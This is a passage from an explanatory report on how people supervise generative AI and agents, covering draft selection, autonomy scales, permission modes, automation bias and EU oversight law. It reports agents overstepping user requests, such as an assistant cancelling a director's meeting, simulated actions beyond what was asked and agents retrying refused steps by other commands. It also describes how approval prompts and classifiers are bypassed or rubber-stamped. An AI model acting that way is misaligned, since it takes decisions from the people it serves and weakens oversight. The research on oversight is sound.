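The time savings are also uncertain. People who only selected headlines spent 45 minutes reading the articles, compared with 29 for those who wrote headlines by hand, and the differences in total time were not statistically significant. The differences in perceived control were not significant either. Participants rated whether they "could influence the final headlines", which anyone who picks one of three can do, and Ding and colleagues consider the question flawed.

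The study used a model from 2022, and few, if any, later studies seem to have repeated the full comparison with newer models. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), writers using writing assistants said they felt in control because they could decide when to ask for suggestions and whether to accept them. A few felt they had lost some control when they ran out of ideas or time and just kept asking for more. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites an experiment in which paragraph-long suggestions reduced writers' sense of ownership more than single-sentence ones did. An official who chooses among complete letters may therefore feel less like their author than one who chooses among opening sentences.

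### Who composes the options?

The main objection to selection is that whoever writes the options has already made part of the decision. If all three drafts leave out the right to appeal, the tenant will not hear about it, whichever one the official chooses.

People may not notice that their options are limited. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI let participants select one, two, four or all six. Participants felt significantly less autonomous with one available action than with two or more, but having two instead of six made no significant difference.

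In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Even so, the study's statistical model estimates that people with four or six options rated their autonomy at about 4.8 out of 7, at least as high as after the first emergency. They may not have realized that every option was bad, so feeling that one has a choice is weak evidence that any of the options is good.

People also rarely think of options the system leaves out. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets, checks its answer against the website and buys them. At the entrance, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed all the children lived in the state.

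To test whether showing alternatives helps, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 48 people two questions about data, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For one question, participants saw a single AI analysis with an extreme result. For the other, they saw three or nine defensible analyses with different results. The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

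weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (result shown − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has a weight of 0.6. Seeing several analyses lowered the weight by an estimated 0.28. It also made the task more than two minutes longer and more mentally demanding. Three analyses seemed to work nearly as well as nine, although the study was too small to confirm this.

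The three analyses were the lowest, middle and highest results, so they probably differed much more than three drafts from the same prompt would. The single analysis was always an extreme one, so the benefit of seeing three would be smaller if agents usually gave a typical result.

The restriction can be more obvious when the system also generates the questions users answer. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people felt less in control when they replied to emails by answering an AI's questions than when they wrote their own prompts or used no AI.

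A limited menu can still improve decisions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. An AI scored every possible move from 0 to 1, and the player could select only moves that satisfied

score of the move + W ≥ score of the best move − ε

where W is a small random bonus. Setting ε to 1 allows every move, while an ε of 0 leaves little more than the AI's favorite. With the menu, players scored about 30 percent higher than players without help and over 2 percent higher than the AI alone.

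The game had one score that everyone wanted to maximize, so players lost little when the AI removed moves that it predicted would score badly. In an office, the criteria the software uses to filter drafts may not match what the office wants. If the software favors short letters, for example, it might remove the only draft that explains the appeal properly.

### Better menus

One reply to the objection is to make the candidates more diverse. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering a few distinct options and pointing out how they differ. It also suggests listing the most likely option first and, where appropriate, selecting it by default. This saves time, but it would make it easy for the official to send the first letter without reading the others.

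The drafts should differ in things the official can reasonably choose, such as tone or paragraph order. If they give different dates, the software should warn the official rather than present the difference as a choice of style.

Designers can also add a "none of these" button. With five independent drafts and a 20 percent chance that each is acceptable, the official needs this button for about one letter in three. The button has to offer a useful next step, such as new drafts from a different instruction. In a study by Ding and colleagues, one participant wanted to go back and pick other keywords when none of the three headlines captured an article's main point, but the software didn't allow it.

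Combining selection with editing gives the official more control than a fixed menu or a single draft. Writers in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) considered it essential to be able to accept, reject or modify suggestions. Editing also reduces the number of drafts needed. If 60 percent of drafts would be acceptable after a small correction, there is a 94 percent chance that the official can use at least one of three independent drafts.

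The official still has to notice what needs correcting, and comparing the drafts won't reveal anything they all leave out. It would probably help to list what the letter must contain before reading any drafts: the new amount, the date, the reason and the right to appeal.

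## How much should the system do on its own, and who sets the level?

Editing and selection both require the model to stop after drafting and wait for the official. Adjustable assistance lets the supervisor set how much the system does before a person must act. At a low setting, the official writes the letter and the model suggests the next few words. At a high setting, an agent reads the tenant's file, writes the letter and sends it.

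### Ten levels, four functions, two dimensions

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for people operating underwater vehicles remotely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's autonomy levels for AI agents to this scale. The table paraphrases the version engineers usually quote, using the letter as the example.

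| Level | What the computer does | The official's letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The official writes and sends it |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Shows every standard letter |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Offers three drafts |
| 4 | Suggests one | Offers one draft |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Sends the draft when the official clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | Sends it after an hour unless the official objects |
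| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends it and notifies the official |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Sends it and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only in cases it selects | Sends it and reports only some letters |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Sends it and reports nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for the tenant, because from level 6 on, a letter can go out without anyone having looked at it.

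Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000. They divided a task into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level. The official could let software collect the file and calculate the new benefit without supervision, but keep drafting at level 4 and sending at level 5. Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to consider first how each level affects the person's performance, and then how reliable the system is and how serious the consequences of its errors are.

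Research on adjustable autonomy added the idea that the level can change during a task. In the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California, software assistants rescheduled their users' meetings. An early version learned from past decisions when to ask the user and when to act alone. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe reported in 2002 that one assistant had canceled a meeting with a division director, and another had postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Their later version weighed the harm of waiting for an answer against the harm of a wrong decision. It could ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time, and act alone if no answer came.

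The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected in 2020 that on scales like these, more automation always means less human control. He put automation and human control on separate axes and argued that good design can achieve a lot of both. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override the settings.

The letter partly supports the objection. Suppose software copies the amount and date from the file, a model writes the draft, and the official can change any word before releasing it. The process is far more automated than typing the letter by hand, but the official has no less control. However, if the office sends 300 letters a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 15 hours. The official then has to hold letters back or release some unread. Automation and control can increase together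 when they concern different decisions, such as the wording and the release. They conflict when the system takes over a decision the official would otherwise make, or produces more than the official has time to check.

### Settings in writing and image tools

IBM researchers described the settings in generative tools a year before they published their six design principles. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, distinguish three kinds of control:

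- **Generic controls** make sense for almost any generative tool, such as the number of outputs and how much they vary.
- **Technology-specific controls** depend on the type of model. Some models of 3D animals, for instance, have sliders for neck and torso length.
- **Domain-specific controls** depend on what the tool makes. They include the reading level of a text, the color palette of an image and the water solubility of a molecule.

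The categories overlap. Temperature, which sets how random a model's choices are, appears under the first two. Weisz and colleagues suggest a high temperature while people are looking for ideas and a lower one once they have settled on a direction. They also cite a study in which beginners dragged a music tool's temperature sliders to both ends to find out what it could do.

A domain-specific control can either constrain the model while it writes or hide outputs that miss the target. If an official sets a maximum reading level for letters, a filter will reliably hide drafts above that level, but it may leave none to choose from.

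Most of these controls change the result but not who does the work. The length of each suggestion does affect who does the work, as does whether the system suggests, drafts or acts. The difference can be as small as where the output appears. Weisz and colleagues note that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot puts its code straight into the file the programmer is working on. They suggest a separate area from which people must copy the text themselves, to help keep faulty output out of finished work.

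### Is a longer suggestion better?

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) compared three levels of help with writing. In 2023, they had 131 people from a university health system, including staff and patients, each write three argumentative texts of at least 250 words: one without help, one with sentence suggestions and one with paragraph suggestions. Pressing the Tab key showed up to five suggestions from GPT-3, which the writer could accept, change or ignore. Two people then rated the texts.

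| Change compared with no help | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 7 | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Writing speed | No clear change | Nearly a fifth faster |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 20 | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Sense of ownership, from 1 to 20 | −3.66 | −5.65 |
| Mental and physical workload | No clear change | No clear change |

Sentence suggestions were therefore worse than no help. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that they made people keep switching between writing and judging, and lose track of the whole argument. Paragraph suggestions most helped people who don't write regularly, who gained 0.53 points, compared with 0.07 for regular writers. Professional writers showed no clear gain, but there were only about seven of them.

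The order of the tasks weakens the comparison. Dhillon and colleagues used three orders, and in all of them paragraph suggestions came either first or directly after sentence suggestions. They report that quality rose by 0.52 points after people had used sentence suggestions, and describe this as a possible learning effect. But the task after sentence suggestions always used paragraph suggestions, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from the benefit of longer suggestions.

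GPT-3 is also much weaker than current models, whose paragraphs would probably improve the texts more. The loss of ownership may persist with stronger models, because it seems to depend on how much of the text people wrote themselves. This loss differs from a loss of control, since participants could reject every suggestion.

People were less satisfied when the system suggested paragraphs than when they wrote without help, even though their texts were better with the suggestions. An official who chooses the setting they like best may therefore not get the best letter.

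### Five roles for the user of an agent

An agent's level of autonomy determines when it has to involve a person. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They treat it as a design decision separate from capability, because a very capable agent can still ask before every step. They illustrate this by describing how one agent would handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States at each of five levels.

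| User's role | What happens in the example | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request | The agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2. Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, leaves the reading to the agent and keeps the data analysis | Edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
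| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, and asks which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable | Pause it, comment and request changes |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only for things like passwords and a final yes to the report's format | Approve or reject, and choose in advance what needs approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers the finished report | Read the log or use an emergency off-switch |

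The names can cause confusion because an older scale by Morris and colleagues, listed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), names the AI's role instead of the user's. Its "consultant" is an AI that helps when someone calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues' consultant is a person who advises an agent that is already in charge.

Shneiderman's objection applies here too. The user and the agent communicate most at level 2, and each level above that reduces both how often the agent consults the user and what the user can do without being asked. But the two don't have to decrease together. An agent could work for an hour without asking a question and still let the official correct its notes or take over at any moment.

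Designers mainly use three interface patterns to give people this kind of control. In **shared planning**, the agent shows its plan before it starts, and the user changes, deletes or adds steps. The user can correct "send the letter, then update the file" with one edit at this stage, but a correction after the letter is sent may mean writing to the tenant again.

**Approval before risky steps** lets the agent do routine work alone, but deciding which steps are risky is difficult. The user can list them in advance, or a separate program can judge them, like the "action guard" of the experimental agent Magentic-UI, which *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes as an external evaluator. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end. Based on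 their own interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, they recommend letting people who refuse a step say whether they reject that one action or the whole approach. Otherwise the agent may try to reach the same result with a different command.

**Interruption** lets the user step in without waiting for a question. It works only if the user is watching and the agent actually stops.

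### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the published usage data comes from Anthropic and concerns its coding agent, Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked for approval of each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. The paper also measured interruptions per turn, where a turn is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping. People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and experienced users did so in around 9 percent.

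Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

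This interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users watch more closely. The interruption rate is per turn, and turns vary in length. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions, an increase from 5 to 9 percent means slightly fewer interruptions per action. Turns do seem to get longer with some kinds of experience. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, each prompt from someone with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

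In the same study, people made on average about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. People also seem to scrutinize plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent submitted but only 3 percent of its requests to act.

Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them. The rate alone can't prove this, because most requests may be harmless. OpenAI found that when it used its coding agent, Codex, internally in March 2026, an automatic reviewer approved 99.1 percent of the agent's requests to go beyond its normal limits. A careful person might also approve nearly everything, so oversight should be judged by whether people catch the few dangerous requests.

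Many people avoid permission requests altogether. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reported problems with agents and files, found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files.

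All of this concerns software, where people can run tests and undo many mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may differ where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The housing office also can't take back a letter it has sent.

### The user, the organization or the system?

The argument for letting users set the level is that they know the task and what they want from it. No single default suits all situations. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' permission decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running.

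But users may not be able to turn their judgment into rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, and another had a model review them. People in the third group set their own standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

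Participants who set their own rules had the least protection. They blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than with approval of every action and 14.5 points less than with automatic review. The rules were rarely too permissive. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through did so because someone approved them when asked. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

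It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. They may have assumed their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases. The three systems also differed in several ways, and no real money or files were at stake. Still, the result suggests that letting users write the rules does not by itself give them more control.

An organization can set limits that a user in a hurry can't remove. OpenAI runs Codex inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that determines where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. Everyday actions go ahead there, and riskier ones stop for review. Claude Code administrators can set the default mode for everyone or turn off automatic approval. The argument for such limits is strongest when a mistake would harm people other than the user, such as the tenant. But administrators can't anticipate every task, and people may switch to tools the organization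 doesn't control if the rules are too strict.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with given tools in a given environment. In the test, the agent would start without any help from a user and get more until it succeeds often enough. This partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent that never asks for help but often fails could receive a low level, even though its users have little say in what it does.

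The newest approach is to have the system assess the risk of each action. Anthropic introduced "auto mode" for Claude Code in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. A classifier model lets safe actions go ahead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to prompting the user. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6 percent.

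This is strong evidence against having the system ask for approval of every command, but weaker evidence for letting it set its own level of autonomy. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. The company also opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

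The three positions can be combined. An organization could set the upper limit, users could choose any level below it, and the system could ask more often than its settings require but never less often. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex's automatic reviewer, describes a similar separation. It calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it changes who answers the agent's requests but does not widen the sandbox.

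For the letter, the office would let the agent read files and write drafts but not send anything without the official's approval. The official would decide whether the agent offers sentences, paragraphs or a full draft. If the file contained two different dates, the agent would stop and ask. An unnecessary question takes a minute of the official's time, but the tenant could lose an appeal if the agent acts on its own when it should have asked. A risk classifier would probably miss a wrong date, though, as a toxicity filter would.

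## Do supervisors notice what needs correcting?

A wrong date in the letter does no harm if the official spots it before the letter goes out. Editing, selection and adjustable assistance all depend on the supervisor being able to tell a good output from a bad one. The official won't correct a date they believe is right, and a "none of these" button doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed that all three drafts are wrong.

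Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians who used decision software. Language models may make it worse because their output is fluent and sounds confident. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists five abilities that people overseeing high-risk systems need, from understanding a system's limits to stopping it. One is awareness of automation bias, which laws rarely mention by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build measures that support these abilities into the system or leave some for the organization using it to implement.

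The article requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. An office could probably comply by teaching its staff about automation bias and giving them a stop button, even if they then missed most mistakes. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

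Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU originally planned to apply it from August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted one in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the article will apply from 2 August 2028. Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on training. Organizations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

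If the housing office were in the EU, a system that decided whose benefit to reduce would count as high-risk. A tool that only drafts the letter after a person has made the decision probably wouldn't, even though a wrong date in the letter could make the tenant miss the chance to appeal.

### How many errors do professionals catch?

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025) reports the most direct test with physicians. Biro, Handley and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages with AI drafts, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the flawed drafts unedited. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. Many of them must therefore have edited a draft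 and still left the error in.

The earlier selection calculation assumed that the official approves only 10 percent of bad drafts, which seems optimistic given these results. If the official approved 70 percent of them, roughly as these physicians did, the acceptable share of approved letters would fall from 69 to 24 percent.

Experience helps supervisors notice what needs correcting, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 suggestions were wrong.

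| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong this often. But rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because a long run of good suggestions gives people more reason to stop checking.

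Professionals do much better when finding errors is the whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues put errors, such as omissions and confusions of left and right, into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3 percent of the errors, and other radiologists and trainees found 80.0 percent. Review also works well for some kinds of draft. *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A doctor checking a dictated note presumably remembers what they said, but the official has no such memory of the tenant's file. The official's task is also to get letters out, so they are more like the physicians who missed most of the errors.

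In live use, physicians at least reject many drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 physicians at a Dutch hospital who sent 919 replies. The physicians started from the draft 58 percent of the time, but kept a substantial part of it in only a quarter of all replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4 percent of the drafts. But rejecting a draft that misses the point is easier than spotting one wrong number in a good draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude from the varying amounts of editing that the tool was safe to use, but they didn't count the errors in the messages patients received.

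### Why people check too little

Supervisors may miss errors because people who trust a tool think less about its output. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Participants who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. They also said their work had shifted from producing material to verifying it and fitting it into the task.

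The survey relied on people's accounts of their own thinking and didn't examine their work, so it can't show whether those who reported less critical thinking also missed more errors. It also doesn't establish that confidence in AI caused them to think less critically, since people may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway.

A supervisor may also see a problem and decide not to fix it. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors in India answer 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a GPT-4o draft by hand, and instructing the model to change its draft. The doctors changed only 23.6 percent of the drafts when editing by hand and 35.4 percent when instructing the model. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft that said one week because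 the advice was "not completely wrong".

Time probably mattered too. The doctors took 52 seconds on average to write an answer and 28 seconds when they had an editable draft. When they changed the draft, however, they took 50 seconds, so they saved nearly all the time on drafts they left alone, which took about 21 seconds each.

Leaving a draft alone is sometimes reasonable, because a draft can be better than unaided work even when it is poorly checked. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They gave 14 harmful ratings to answers written from scratch, seven to edited drafts and five to drafts changed by instruction. The answers written from scratch were about a quarter as long, which may explain some of the difference.

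### Whose judgment does the edited text express?

A model's draft can also change what the supervisor recommends. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six radiation oncologists to answer messages from fictional cancer patients and then to edit replies by GPT-4. The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160.

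The drafts contained more general information and advice on managing symptoms at home than the physicians' own replies, but less often included instructions to come in. The edited replies were much closer in content to the drafts than to the physicians' own replies. Agreement between physicians also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could be an improvement if the drafts were right, but in 11 of 156 assessments the physicians judged that an unedited draft risked severe harm, and in one that it risked death, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the case was.

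Chen and colleagues conclude that physicians who mean to use only the model's wording may also adopt its assessment. Similarly, the official might intend to encourage the tenant to appeal but, after reading a draft that calls the appeal a formality, only tidy that sentence.

A deliberately biased writing assistant can change people's opinions as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to favor one side. These participants were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people without an assistant. In a survey afterward, their own opinions had also shifted towards it.

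In two later experiments, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar shifts among 2,582 people who wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. The suggestions changed people's opinions more than similar arguments presented as ordinary text did, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift in their opinions.

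Any measure of control that compares the output with what the supervisor wants has a problem if reading the output changes what the supervisor wants. Chang and colleagues' steering error, for example, treats the user's goal as fixed. If reading a draft brings the goal closer to the draft, the error shrinks even though the text hasn't changed. An official reviewing a drafted letter could then sincerely report that it says exactly what they wanted, although they would have wanted something else an hour earlier.

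Changing one's mind isn't always a loss of control. A draft may remind the official of a good reason to be brief, and a letter based on that reason is still the official's own. It is more worrying when people don't know that the draft has influenced them. The experiments also dealt with contested opinions and used assistants that always argued for the same side. A biased assistant is more likely to change the official's view of how much to say about the appeal than their belief about a date, which they can look up in the file.

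### Does requiring a human check make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them, and that by assuming they can, the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have rejected.

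Suppose a vendor offers the housing office a tool that gets the date wrong in 5 percent of letters. The tool is unacceptable on its own, but if an official must approve every letter, the office can call the process safe and buy the tool. When a tenant later loses an appeal because of a wrong date, the official who approved the letter is blamed, not the vendor or the manager who chose the tool.

The Dutch hospital is a milder example of how much can depend on review. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues write that the hospital's drafting tool falls outside EU rules for medical devices because it has no medical purpose and doesn't support clinical decisions. They add that a clinician always reviews the output. But if physicians tend to adopt the recommendations in drafts, as the oncologists in Boston did, such a tool can influence clinical decisions whatever its stated purpose.

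Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

The evidence on reviewed drafts supports Green's concern but doesn't show that human checking is useless. Reviewers catch from about a quarter to almost nine in ten errors, depending on the people, the errors and the task. People also make mistakes without AI, so a fair test compares the whole process with and without the AI tool. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes measuring the share of working time the tool saves and the change in the share of finished work that contains an error. Independent auditors would count the errors without knowing which work involved the tool.

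### How much checking is worth it?

Lijo also offers a simple model of checking, borrowed from the mathematics of searching for hidden objects. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to fix one, and c the minutes it costs people later if the error goes out. Checking pays only when q is above a threshold q₀, and the best checking time V\* follows from it:

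q₀ = κ / (c − R)

V\* = κ ln(q / q₀)

Someone who checks for this long lets errors through at the rate q₀, however often the model makes them.

Suppose the official needs two minutes on average to find an error and one minute to fix it, and a wrong letter takes 201 minutes to deal with later. Fixing the error early then saves 200 minutes, so the threshold is 2/200, or 1 percent.

| Situation | Checking time per letter | Wrong letters sent |
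|---|---|---|
| 10% of drafts are wrong, and the official knows it | 4.6 min | 1% |
| 5% are wrong, and the official knows it | 3.2 min | 1% |
| 10% are wrong, but the official believes only 2% are | 1.4 min | 5% |
| 10% are wrong, the official knows it, and errors take half as long to find | 3.0 min | 0.5% |

The better model in the second row saves time but doesn't reduce the number of wrong letters, because the official checks less. Trusting the model too much makes the work faster but worse. Making errors easier to find improves both speed and accuracy.

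The results also depend on whose losses count. If the office ignores the tenant's time and counts a wrong letter as a loss of only 41 minutes, the threshold rises to 5 percent, and 5 percent of the letters a well-informed official sends will be wrong.

Real officials don't calculate like this, and Lijo tested the model's predictions only on AI reviewers. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs when it assumed an error rate one-tenth of the drafting model's true rate, and in none when it used the true rate. Some evidence suggests that people behave similarly. In a study of consultants that Lijo cites, those who used AI on a task just beyond its abilities were faster but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or had little to lose by being wrong.

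### What makes checking better

Marking doubtful passages can help people find errors faster, but only if the software marks the right ones. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) with 30 programmers who used AI-written code. Highlighting the tokens the model had given the lowest probability didn't help. Highlighting the tokens that a separate model predicted programmers would change made the work faster and the edits better targeted. In the official's case, the model may give a wrong date a high probability, so highlighting low-probability tokens would miss it. Highlighting may also lead people to read the unmarked text less carefully.

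Explanations are a less reliable aid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that showing the reasons for an AI's decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. Supervisors may likewise be more convinced by a wrong date if the model explains it fluently.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately received the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thought.

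Listing the letter's facts before reading any drafts works in the same way, and would also help with selection. The list records what the official meant to say, in case the draft changes their mind. At one minute per letter, this would take five hours a day in an office that sends 300 letters daily.

Training has a more modest effect. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that people who had experienced failures of a decision aid during training checked its advice more afterward, though not completely. General lessons about AI don't seem to be enough. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases. Half saw ChatGPT advice with errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3 percent on average, while the other half saw advice without errors and scored 84.9 percent. The trial had no untrained group, so the course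 may have helped somewhat, but it didn't stop the wrong advice from lowering scores.

Software can also look for errors itself. In the radiology test, GPT-4 caught 82.7 percent of the errors, about as many as the less senior radiologists. It took 3.5 seconds per report, compared with 25.1 for the fastest human reader. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors every system missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it isn't clear how much time an author would waste on them.

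AI checkers are particularly weak at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues compared complete medical notes with copies from which they had removed one fact. Eight versions of an AI checker scored the incomplete note lower 50 to 63 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. When a fact had been added or altered instead, they scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught few errors of either kind, but they caught omissions about as often as false statements, so humans may not share this weakness to the same degree.

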